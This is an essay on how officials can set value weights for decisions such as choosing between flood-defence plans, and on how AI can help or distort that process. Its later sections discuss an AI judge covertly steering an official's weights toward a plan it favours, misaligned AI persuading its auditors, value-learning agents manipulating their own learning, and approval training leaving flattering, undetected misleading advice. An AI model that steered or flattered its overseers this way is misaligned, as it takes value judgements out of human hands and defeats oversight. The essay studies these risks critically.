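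Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives a reason to extend this from facts to morals. If the ancient Greeks had been able to give a superintelligent AI its goals, they might have told it to promote virtues such as a glorious death in battle. Later generations would have been better off if the Greeks had told it to work out what the Greeks themselves would want after hearing more arguments. Value weights that seem sensible today could look just as bad in a few centuries.

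Yudkowsky recognises that an improved wish may be very far from the original. People would readily agree with a wish close to their own if someone explained it, but they would find a very distant one incomprehensible. A delegation chain may also end in a verdict that the first person in it couldn't follow, but somebody looked at and chose each successor. Without a chain, people have to trust the AI's account of what they would have become. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the idea only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target.

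Christiano (2012) tried to make such a goal precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He defined it as a calculation about a hypothetical person who has a computer and an enormous amount of time to think. He believed this was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" standard, but not an adequate solution to controlling AI. An AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract calculation, and a person who thinks for that long in such strange conditions might reach conclusions that real people would reject. The 2021 version is less precise, but the people in it live ordinary lives under the AI's protection, and it relies on predictions about the future, many of which a capable AI would need to make anyway.

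### Vetoes and minimum standards

One simpler way people can also postpone the weighing is to say what they refuse to accept and leave the rest open. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be conservative about humanity's "yes" and to listen carefully for its "no". He imagined an 80% chance that our distant successors will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

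The difference comes from how much each instruction rules out. If there are 1,000 possible plans, a veto on one leaves 999 for later, while an order to carry one out leaves only that one. A mistaken veto therefore usually does less harm than a mistaken order. However, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building this rule into an AI from the start, because rules that limit an AI's influence could also make its starting instructions too hard to improve.

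Suppose the flood officials replace their weights with a limit: no plan may destroy more than 500 hectares of wetland. Plan A destroys 600, so they choose Plan B without having to decide how much a hectare is worth. With a limit of 700, both plans pass, and the officials still have to choose between them. Suppose they keep the limit of 500 and add that no family may be moved against its will. If some of the 300 families in the village refuse to go, Plan B fails too. The AI might find a third plan that meets both standards. If it can't, the officials will have to relax one of them, and to choose which, they will have to weigh the families against the wetland.

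A limit also implies trade-offs, and they can be strange. Under the 500-hectare rule, the first 500 hectares count for nothing and the next one outweighs any number of lives. The officials would have to reject Plan A even if engineers improved it to avert 200 deaths instead of 120. A veto makes more sense where people refuse to trade, as some of the households in Ghana and Kenya did when they chose between children's lives and cash, but few people feel that way about the 501st hectare.

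Minimum standards might also secure much less than people could have had. In *No Easy Eutopia*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best feasible one. They consider the view that only a narrow range of futures would qualify. One reason, which MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, discusses, is that the value of the future may be a product of several factors instead of a sum. If there were seven factors and a minimum standard guaranteed 90% on each, the additive model would give a score of 0.9. But the product would be

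0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

which is already less than half. If any factor were zero, the whole product would be zero, whereas leaving out the wetland can cost the flood plans at most 0.2.

Whether value works like this is itself a disputed question of value. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with only a small fraction of the best possible future's value could still be a very good place to live, and that our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be an example. Standards of this kind are better suited to preventing disasters than to finding the best outcome, but for a sea wall, preventing disasters may be all anyone wants.

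### Keeping the question open

Plan C, the one with the brain scans, could be changed so that officials don't yet have to decide what a copy is worth. The AI would scan the 40 people before they drowned but store the scans without running them. If people later concluded that a copy is a survivor, they could start the copies. If they concluded the opposite, they would have lost little more than the cost of scanning and storage. Officials could support this without giving a copy any particular weight, as long as they thought a copy might matter. Refusing to make the scans would rule out ever copying those 40 people, because nobody could scan them afterwards.

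Even this isn't completely neutral, because some of the 40 might object to being scanned, and if copies are people, they lose years with their families while the scans sit in storage. But these harms are small compared with wrongly deleting 40 people.

MacAskill recommends something similar for civilisation as a whole. He wants society to aim for "viatopia", which *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* describes as a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. This could work even if very few futures are near the best. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that hardly any ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to make them. Later generations could likewise reach a near-best future if they knew what it was and wanted to reach it. Waiting gives them time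 to learn what such a future would be, but doesn't ensure that they will want to bring it about.

### What it costs to wait

A storm may arrive before the officials have decided what a hectare of wetland is worth. Suppose they value an averted death at $10m and expect ten years of study to lead them to value a hectare at either $1m or $6m, which they consider equally likely. Plan B costs $2bn more than Plan A, averts 40 more deaths and saves 500 more hectares.

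| | Wetland worth $1m a hectare | Wetland worth $6m a hectare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A now | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Choose B now | −$1.1bn | +$1.4bn | +$0.15bn |
| Wait, then choose | $0 | +$1.4bn | +$0.7bn |

The figures are each policy's advantage over building A, before subtracting the cost of the delay. Waiting is worth $0.55bn more than choosing B now, or 55 lives at $10m each. If more than 55 people are likely to drown during the unprotected decade, the officials should build now. But at $33m per death, B is nearly as good as A even if wetland is worth only $1m a hectare, so waiting gains just $90m, or fewer than three lives. The officials can therefore postpone pricing a hectare, but they need a price for a life to decide whether they should. A cheap temporary barrier would make the delay less deadly.

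Some larger decisions may also be hard to reverse. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. A good part of the current uncertainty about how well things will go would then be settled within decades. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists possible causes, including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the design of new kinds of beings. The estimate is one philosopher's judgement, and he isn't confident these events will happen, but if they do, people who are still reflecting will find that others have decided for them.

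Christiano and colleagues have a partial answer. If people's own AI is as capable as its rivals, it can gather as much influence as those rivals while its owners are still deciding what they value. Money and computing power are useful for almost any purpose, so someone can compete for them without a final goal. But people with simple, settled aims may have an advantage in shaping what other people value. They know what they want others to believe, and they can easily check whether they have succeeded. Someone who is still unsure has to stay open to good arguments while keeping out bad ones, which is much harder.

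### Who counts as wiser?

People use their current values to pick a wiser successor. An official who loves the wetland may distrust any future self who cares less about it, even if that self changed for good reasons. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes a similar problem in AI agents that learn values. Unlike an agent that learns facts, such an agent already has values of the kind it is learning, and these can lead it to resist new ones or manipulate the learning process. He shows how to prevent the manipulation completely in agents that keep a probability for each set of values they might adopt, but people don't keep their values in that form.

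Yudkowsky accepts that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum" and that someone has to give the AI a satisfactory way of working out what people would want before it can find a better one. Arbital adds that this starting point has to distinguish valid arguments from other things that change people's minds. Otherwise, if a spinning pattern of pixels hacked someone's brain, the change in their views would count as moral progress.

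People may find it easier to agree on what makes a good judge than on value weights. Officials who disagree about the price of a life could still agree that a judge should be well informed, rested and free from threats. But one official might trust the successor who spent the week with economists, and another the one who spent it with priests. Both successors would be calm and well informed, yet the chains that started with them could reach very different conclusions.

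Christiano and colleagues reply that people already face this problem, since everyone makes daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow and hopes that their later selves will judge well. This is a good answer to the objection that the chain is worse than ordinary life, but it doesn't assure us that the chain leads to the right verdict. Christiano and colleagues say themselves that it isn't clear whether the chain leads somewhere good. They add that if our successors can't work out what to do even with all the tools they could build, there is probably no hope of a solution anyway.

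### Small pushes on a long chain

One handover a day adds up to about 3,650 in ten years. Suppose each one shifts a person's values by one unit, too little for anyone to notice from one day to the next. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel out, and the typical total is about √3,650, or 60 units. If they all go the same way, the total is 3,650 units. A weak influence that always pushes in one direction is therefore far more dangerous than ordinary changes of mind.

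Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years after watching it, someone decides to devote their life to making paperclips, and nothing in those five years looks wrong to them. Their AI could detect the manipulation without understanding how the advertisement worked. The person could have seen many other advertisements instead, and at the time had no reason to prefer one to another. After almost any of the others, they would have ended up thinking that a world full of paperclips would be bad, so the AI can treat their actual conclusion as a fluke and ignore it.

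This comparison catches influences that appear in only one history. If nearly every possible history includes the same influence, such as constant conversation with AI advisers, the average will include it too. The average can also be wrong when good judgement depends on rare conditions. Christiano and colleagues imagine that most mixtures of gases in the air would slowly drive people mad, so an AI that averaged over all of them would conclude that madness is the proper result of reflection. They suggest that the AI favour conditions like those in which humans have always lived. That seems sensible for air, but it is harder to apply to ideas, because a society with no new ideas would not become wiser.

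Human values may be unreliable outside the circumstances in which people formed them, just as image classifiers can fail on pictures unlike their training data. Even an AI that sincerely tried to please people could offer them pleasures they can't resist, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely convincing. It could also speed up technology more than philosophy, since developers can test a new engine more easily than a new moral idea. People would then have to make harder decisions without being any better at making them. Gut feelings offer some protection, as when someone rejects a clever argument for mass murder, but they too come from a narrow range of experience.

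The people at the end of the chain might also have a reason not to report that their history took a bad turn. If they did, the AI would choose a different action today, and they would never exist. Christiano and colleagues propose that people judge futures other than their own, so that an AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants of a future easy to satisfy. But the judges could still rate their own world too generously compared with the others.

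### When keeping one option closes another

The officials can't choose between the flood plans just by trying to keep options open. Plan A keeps the village where it is and leaves $2bn unspent, while Plan B saves 500 hectares of wetland. The $2bn could pay for thousands of projects and the wetland has only a few uses, so counting options would favour A. But no amount of money can quickly replace a wetland that took centuries to form. To decide which options are worth keeping, the officials have to estimate how much future people would mind losing each one, which is a rough form of weighting.

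Doing nothing isn't always safe either. If creatures that seem to have feelings evolved in a computer game, shutting it down might be a terrible wrong, but running it forever would use up resources that could do more good elsewhere. Saving the game and stopping it might postpone the decision, as with the stored brain scans, but if nobody ever restarts it, the result for the creatures may be the same as deletion.

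Postponement works best when waiting does little harm and people have good reason to expect later judges to know more. The status of copied brains meets both conditions, and so might the moral status of alien life or the question of what to do with distant galaxies, provided nobody else claims them first. Postponement works badly for the monetary value of a life in this year's flood budget, because people will drown in the meantime. It also works badly for a discount rate, because a government that hasn't chosen one must still decide how much to spend on the future this year, and may use whatever rate that spending implies. Officials can therefore leave many of the strangest judgements to their successors, but they still have to weigh lives, money and land themselves, partly because they need those weights to decide how long the strange questions can wait.

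## What help can AI give with setting weights?

Officials who have to put a price on lives and wetland this year can at least get help from computers. This kind of help dates from 1973, when Hammond and his colleague Brehmer developed an interactive program called POLICY. People used it to set out the weights behind their judgements, compare them with someone else's, change them, and see how each change affected the disagreement.

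Dhami and Mumpower report that feedback of this kind helps people resolve conflicts faster. One reason may be that people can disagree about a case without disagreeing much about the weights. In experiments that Brehmer described in 1976, pairs of people who had learned to judge differently worked through a series of problems together. Their weights became more alike, but each person applied them less consistently, and this inconsistency caused more of the conflict than the differences in weights did. Two officials in that position might quarrel over Plans A and B even though both sets of weights favour B, and a program like POLICY could show them this.

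In tasks with a right answer, people's accuracy improved much more when they learned how the evidence related to that answer than when they learned only how they had been weighting it. Value weights have no right answer, so a program can show an official the $33m, but only the official can decide whether that is too much.

Current AI systems can do far more than POLICY could. The table orders the kinds of help by how much of the value judgement they take over.

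| Help | What goes in | What comes out | What officials still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | The officials' weights and each plan's levels | Scores of 0.605 and 0.655 | Every weight |
| Showing implications | The officials' weights or comparisons | A price of $33m per death, and any contradictions | Whether to change the weights |
| Suggesting attributes | A description of the decision | Displacement, as a possible fourth attribute | Whether it matters, and how much |
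| Questioning and arguing | The officials' answers so far | New cases to judge, and objections | Their answers |
| Predicting weights | Past choices or conversations | An estimate of an official's weights | Whether the estimate is right |
| Proposing weights | The plans and background documents | A full set of weights | Whether to accept them |

### Adding up and checking for contradictions

A language model can help when finding out how well each option does means reading through documents. *One for All* (2025) trained three language models on a small amount of data for tasks such as evaluating suppliers, and reports that they performed about as well as human experts. The models benefited more from worked examples when their instructions also included the weights. This is evidence that AI can apply weights, which is a different skill from choosing them. It is safer to have the model report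 how well each option does and let a spreadsheet multiply by the weights and add up the scores, because officials can then see that their weights were used.

An AI can also check an official's answers against each other. Suppose the official says that averting 200 deaths is twice as valuable as saving $4bn, and that saving $4bn is 1.5 times as valuable as saving all the wetland. Averting the deaths should then be three times as valuable as saving the wetland, but the official calls those two equal. A method that Saaty published in 1977 puts such answers in a table A, in which each entry is how many times as valuable one change is as another. It then finds the weights w that solve

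Aw = λw

for the largest possible λ. If there are K attributes and the answers fit together perfectly, λ equals K. Otherwise it is larger, and the inconsistency is

(λ − K) / (K − 1)

Here λ is about 3.14, so the inconsistency is about 0.07. Analysts divide this by 0.58, the average for random answers with three attributes, which gives the official a result of 0.12. They usually ask people to reconsider their answers if the result is above 0.10.

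The official could remove the contradiction by changing any one of the three answers. Changing the comparison between deaths and wetland leaves the price at $40m per death averted, while changing the comparison between deaths and cost lowers it to about $13m. An AI that resolved the contradiction on its own would therefore be making a value judgement. Consistent answers can also be mistaken. The official who gave 100, 60 and 40 points would pass a consistency test without knowing about the $33m.

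People outside an agency can use these checks too. Caputo wants courts, legislators and the public to have AI tools for testing the assumptions and trade-offs in the agency's decisions.

### Suggesting attributes that nobody listed

People leave out nearly half of their own relevant objectives, so an AI's suggestions could be very useful. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert tested this on six decisions, such as how to evacuate large buildings and how to plan cybersecurity, for which decision analysts had already published carefully argued lists of objectives. For each decision, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, for objectives, once with a simple request and once with detailed guidance. They scored the twelve resulting lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and analysts who had written the original papers reviewed the scores.

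Most of the individual objectives were good, with median scores of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable, but the lists as a whole were poor, with medians of 2.75 for completeness and 3 for avoiding redundancy. For building evacuation, the model produced 20 objectives but left out the risk to rescuers. For automated driving, it left out speed and comfort. Keeney, who had written the published list on evacuation, thought the model's lists "better than most individuals could create" but not good enough for a serious analysis.

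Many of the surplus objectives mattered only as a means to something else. For example, a short response time in an automated car is valuable because it prevents accidents. Including both the means and the end can distort the weights. Suppose an AI adds evacuation speed to the flood table, and the officials care about it only because it saves lives. They give it a weight of 0.1 and scale the other weights down to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. If plans with faster evacuation also avert more deaths, saving lives now has a total weight of 0.55, and the price of averting a death rises from $33m to about $41m.

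The detailed guidance included an instruction to leave out such objectives, but it hardly helped. For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert also combined step-by-step prompts with their own expert critique. The lists shrank to six objectives each, and the scores for avoiding redundancy rose from 2 and 2.5 to 5. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 on one list and fell from 5 to 4.5 on the other. Newer models may need less correction, although Simon and Siebert found broadly similar weaknesses in several other models of the time.

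These faults are tolerable in a source of suggestions, because an official can quickly reject an irrelevant attribute but may never think of a missing one. Simon and Siebert recommend that people list their own objectives before looking at the AI's list, so that the AI's list doesn't anchor them, and that an analyst then merge the two and remove overlaps. They demonstrated this on a defence department's energy policy, reducing an invented human list of nine objectives and an AI list of twelve to a final list of six.

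### Questions and objections

Once officials have a longer list of attributes, an AI can ask questions that help them work out how much each one matters to them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this approach with 388 participants. GPT-4 questioned some of them for five minutes about one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Depending on the group, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented cases for people to judge. The other participants described their preferences in writing or labelled examples. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers from their earlier responses.

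GPT-4's predictions were better after an interview than after a written description in six of ten comparisons, and people found the interviews no more demanding. The advantage over other methods was statistically clear for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral question. Written descriptions can also mislead. One participant in the study wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

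Invented cases could help flood officials in the same way. An AI might ask whether they would pay as much to protect people who built houses on the beach despite a government warning. If not, they care about something that isn't in the table.

*Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI systems should help people form preferences as well as report them. It tested language models with a simulated user who formed some preferences only after seeing new features of the options. No model recovered more than 54% of the user's preferences. The models often asked the user to confirm information they already had, such as whether "mystery/thriller" was a hard requirement for a film, when they should have been finding films that raised something new. An AI that kept asking an official whether a weight of 0.5 was firm would make the same mistake. It would learn more by showing the official two designs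 for the same coast and asking which one to build.

An AI can also argue against an answer. If an official settles on $33m per death, the AI could point out how many more people the same money would save in hospitals. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which people's stated preferences were more stable after they considered trade-offs or other points of view. The official still gives the final answer, but the conversation may influence it. Li and colleagues found no sign that their interviews had changed people's preferences. But *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking to an AI temporarily shifted people's value priorities, even though the AI was instructed not to recommend anything.

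### Predicting what someone would choose

An AI can also estimate people's weights from their choices. This is difficult because options usually differ in many ways, so the same choice fits many sets of weights. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, reduce the possibilities by having a language model name ten dimensions likely to matter, such as privacy and respect for tradition in moral dilemmas. They tested the method on 450 people who judged dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. In some groups, people also saw what the program had inferred from each choice and could reject or adjust it.

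Using the named dimensions instead of ten random ones improved predictions of people's other choices by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. On dilemmas, letting people reject inferences added another 4.5 points, and letting them adjust the strength of each inference added 2.3. These corrections helped most when the program had seen only a few choices.

An official could use such a program by picking the plan they prefer from each of 20 pairs of invented flood plans. The program might then display "You would pay about $33m to avert a death", and the official could reply that this is far too high. This method suits people who can recognise their weights more easily than they can describe them. But the program can weight only the dimensions it has listed, so the official would have to check those too.

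Other systems infer values from conversation. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with an AI companion for about a month, then had an AI fill in a 57-question survey of values on their behalf. Its answers agreed moderately well with theirs, but it overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. One participant noticed that the AI ranked technology and mathematics above subjects that had never come up in their chats. Another pointed out that if someone talks mostly about their job, the AI will base its impression of them on that. An official's emails might be mostly about budgets, which would lead an AI to overestimate how much the official cares about cost.

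Predictions can also help groups whose members disagree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a group might accept. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the leading statements. Members vote on these and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set.

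The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and often moved towards a shared view. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that the simulated election was the part of the system most responsible for statements that groups strongly endorsed. It also reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but that the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. That might be desirable, but the participants didn't make this decision about whose views count.

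A shared statement doesn't settle a value weight either. An official who would pay $10m to avert a death and one who would pay $33m could both endorse a sentence about protecting lives at reasonable cost. To build a sea wall, they would still need to agree on a price, or at least a range. People can reach numerical agreements like this without AI, but it takes a long time. The same essay describes how patients, doctors and others in the United States helped design a new formula for allocating kidneys that weighs ten variables. The process took 20 years.

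### Letting AI propose the weights

Some systems produce a full set of weights without asking anyone what they value. In *Doc2AHP* (2026), several AI "experts" compare criteria drawn from documents, and an AI "leader" adds guidance, for example that safety should matter significantly more than cost. The program then calculates weights that fit the guidance and come close to the experts' comparisons. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) uses a simulated panel of security experts to set ten weights, with a written reason for each comparison. In *CritLens* (2026), by contrast, a language model drafts the criteria and starting weights for a purchase, such as printers for a remote team, and the user reviews them.

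The quickest help for officials would be for the AI to propose weights and give its reasons. They could read the reasons and change any number they disliked. But they would be starting from the AI's weights instead of their own, and if they changed nothing, the AI would in effect have made the value judgement.

The order in which a model sees two options can affect its answer. Yang and colleagues therefore have the model compare each pair of criteria twice, once in each order, and count the pair as equal if the answers conflict. If the full set of comparisons is too inconsistent, the model repeats them, and the program keeps the new set only if it is more consistent. On six benchmarks, using the resulting weights picked the preferred response more accurately than using equal weights.

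*Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether AI systems choose the same criteria as people. With the model Qwen2.5, a team of AI agents produced the list closest to the human criteria in 38 of 75 cases, more often than any other method. Asking one model to carry out the whole procedure in a single step worked less well, and with GPT-4o mini this method came closest in only 13 cases. However, another language model decided which list was closest, so the measure of agreement with humans also depended on an AI's judgement.

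An AI that proposes weights may also have its own default trade-offs. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured these by having models choose between investment portfolios. The models' preferences were mostly orderly, but they often favoured one of two identical portfolios because of its label or its position on the list. The researchers could also train a model to have a particular level of risk aversion. An AI's proposal for flood defences might therefore depend on which plan it read first, or on preferences a developer had trained into it.

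Some models may have no consistent weights to propose on moral questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) had models judge violations of seven moral principles and found that some models' choices didn't fit any ranking of the principles.

Even a consistent model may weigh things differently from people. In a small study for *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), 25 people judged which of two individuals was morally better, based on their past actions. In five of the ten comparisons, one individual had done something very good and something mildly bad, and the other had done two mildly good things. In those five, people's choices agreed with the combined verdict of ten language models about as often as random choices would have.

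Defaults can differ between models too. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Intertemporal Preferences?*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people when choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and that GPT-3.5 prioritized an earlier reward over a larger one. Those models are long out of date, but the result shows why officials should test any new model's defaults before using it to weigh future floods against present costs.

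### Which results bear on competence?

Studies judge AI help by people's satisfaction, agreement, consistency, or how well the AI predicts later choices. These measures can conflict. In the film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people who could reject the program's inferences clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes, but their corrections did not improve its predictions of what they would choose.

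People's satisfaction with an AI is weak evidence that it has found their weights. In a study by Yun and colleagues, 13 of the 20 participants ended up convinced that AI can understand human values, but the researchers warn that a persuasive explanation can convince people even when it is wrong. When an AI answered personal questions in each participant's style, participants rated its answers 4.83 out of 6 for how much the answers sounded like their own. A version that wasn't personalised still scored 3.70.

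Agreement matters to a government that has to act, but two officials can agree on a weight that neither understands. Consistency is useful for finding mistakes, but it becomes less informative once an AI helps produce it, because the AI can make anyone's answers consistent by changing a few of them.

Predicting someone's later choices comes closer to measuring competence, because it tests whether the weights match how that person chooses. But an official who always overlooks the wetland when comparing plans will also overlook it in the test cases. An AI that predicted those choices perfectly would have learned the official's mistake along with their values.

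A better test would start with an official who would pay $10m to avert a death but has set weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The AI would show the official the prices those weights imply, suggest missing attributes and raise objections. Some months later, the official would set the weights again and judge new plans without the AI. If the new weights were close to 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31, or differed for reasons the official could explain, and the official still accepted the plans that ranked highest under the new weights, the AI would have made the official better at setting weights.

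## Do the values stay human when AI helps to weigh them?

Officials let an AI judge report the facts because other people can check them, but they set the weights themselves so that the judge doesn't choose the plan. If an AI also helps set the weights, it could end up choosing the plan.

Suppose the judge favours Plan A, but Plan B leads by 0.05 under the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The judge could reverse this with a false finding, but it would have to report that B averts fewer than 140 deaths instead of 160, and an engineer who reran the storm model could catch that. It could also reverse the result by persuading the official to move slightly more than 0.05 of the weight from wetland to cost. The price of a death averted would then fall from $33m to about $29m, and the price of a hectare from $2.7m to $1.7m. Neither figure looks strange, and no calculation can show that either is wrong.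 The official would probably believe in them too, having just heard good arguments for them.

This could happen without anyone intending it. An AI might lean slightly towards saving money because of the text it learned from or the ratings its developers used. It would then pull everyone it advised in that direction.

### Help and substitution

Most people take advice on important decisions, and we don't usually say that their advisers made the decisions for them. A patient choosing between surgery and tablets may have no firm view until a doctor asks whether they mind more about pain now or disability in ten years. Lawyers and friends ask similar questions. If their advice leaves the decision with the person being advised, an AI's advice could leave it with an official. Refusing advice doesn't guarantee control, because an official who writes 0.5 without knowing that it implies a value of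 $33m per life is hardly more in charge than one who changes the number after a conversation.

Whether advice counts as help depends partly on how it changes someone's mind. Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. By this standard, an AI may tell an official that $33m would save more people if it went to hospitals, as long as that is true, but it may not invent a figure and claim that other governments use it.

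But an adviser can also steer people by choosing which true things to mention. An AI that talks only about hospitals will tend to lower the price an official puts on averting a death, and one that talks only about families who drowned in past floods will tend to raise it. Another useful check is therefore whether the official would have reached a similar figure with a different competent adviser. If they would settle near $10m after talking to any of several good assistants, the figure mostly reflects the official, but if one assistant would lead them to $10m and another to $30m, it mostly reflects the assistant.

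Human advisers don't always pass this test. A surgeon and a physiotherapist might leave the same patient with opposite preferences. But human advisers lean in different directions, so their influence partly cancels out across a country, whereas a single AI system might advise every ministry.

People may also resist an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, though an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They seemed to see little point in arguing with something whose position they couldn't change.

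### Reliance when there is a right answer

Over-reliance is easiest to measure on questions with right answers. Jain and colleagues had people judge whether sentences written by an AI were accurate, with various kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The fact-checker was right about only 60.5% of the 280 sentences on which it was least confident, and people did better on these without it.

Some participants saw the fact-checker's verdict along with its reasoning or its confidence, and they did worse than people without help when the verdict was wrong. Others saw only the searches and quotations the fact-checker had collected. When its verdict was right, they were accurate 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help.

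This suggests that an AI should give officials the material for a judgement and withhold its own conclusion. But when Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with raters who had more practice, seeing the evidence alone no longer made them more accurate. Adding the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that combining human and AI judgements gained only 0.4 points. It also tested showing people a model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the model was unsure. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They improved mainly where the model's suggestions were right, and rarely managed to overrule it where it was wrong.

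Questioning the AI doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult a model that they knew was usually but not always right. After talking to it, they answered 71% correctly, up from 55%. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

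Half of these participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Overall, they did no better than those who simply consulted the model, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. In a second experiment, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

An official who sets a price for wetland never finds out whether it was correct. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on that situation. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the always-right AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the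 always-wrong AI 48% of the time, and with the always-right one no more often.

All of these tasks had correct answers, so applying the results to value weights is an inference. It may overstate the danger, since people probably hold on to their values more firmly than to a guess about Lojban. It may also understate it, because someone working out a preference for the first time has less of an existing view to rely on. Jain and colleagues mention moral reasoning as an area where researchers may already lack reliable answers to test people against. For weights, over-reliance would have to mean accepting a weight from an AI that one wouldn't endorse on reflection, rather than following the AI into a wrong answer.

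### What persuasion can do

Researchers can measure influence on political opinions without deciding which opinion is right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human experts argue for policies in text conversations with members of the public, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

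The AI systems seem to have won largely by making many claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. People's sense that the other side had made things up was also almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems could use persuasion on the people who audit them.

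Those AI systems had instructions to persuade, and the participants had agreed to a conversation about the policy. Influence seems to be much weaker when an argument only comes up in passing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

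Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds no evidence that the strong effects in studies carry over to the real world.

An official who asks an AI for help with weights spends the whole session on them, unlike someone who chats about other things for two months. The official has also asked for arguments, as in an open conversation. But if the AI has a hidden bias, the official doesn't know its direction, as in the covert version. The experiment didn't test that combination, so neither the 1 point nor the 21 is a good estimate for it.

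Restricting an AI to facts wouldn't necessarily remove its influence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that supplied facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as an AI that was trying to persuade them. Facts ought to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but the result is less reassuring for value weights, because an AI can influence the weights an official sets by choosing which facts to present.

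Accuracy removes some of the danger. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI systems could strengthen conspiracy beliefs as well as weaken them. Instructing the systems to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to strengthen such beliefs.

### Errors that people approve

The way developers train an AI can also make its advice go wrong. Suppose they train an assistant to advise officials on value weights, and reward it whenever the officials approve of its advice. At first, 20 of every 100 pieces of advice are misleading, and officials notice and reject 15 of these. If training removes exactly those 15, the share of misleading advice falls from 20% to about 6%. But officials don't notice the remaining 5, so they may conclude that the assistant's advice is never misleading.

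Bowkis and colleagues expect training on approval to have this effect even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. When an AI advises on weights, the errors that survive training may be the ones people like to hear. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, so an assistant might learn to tell officials that the first weight they chose was wise.

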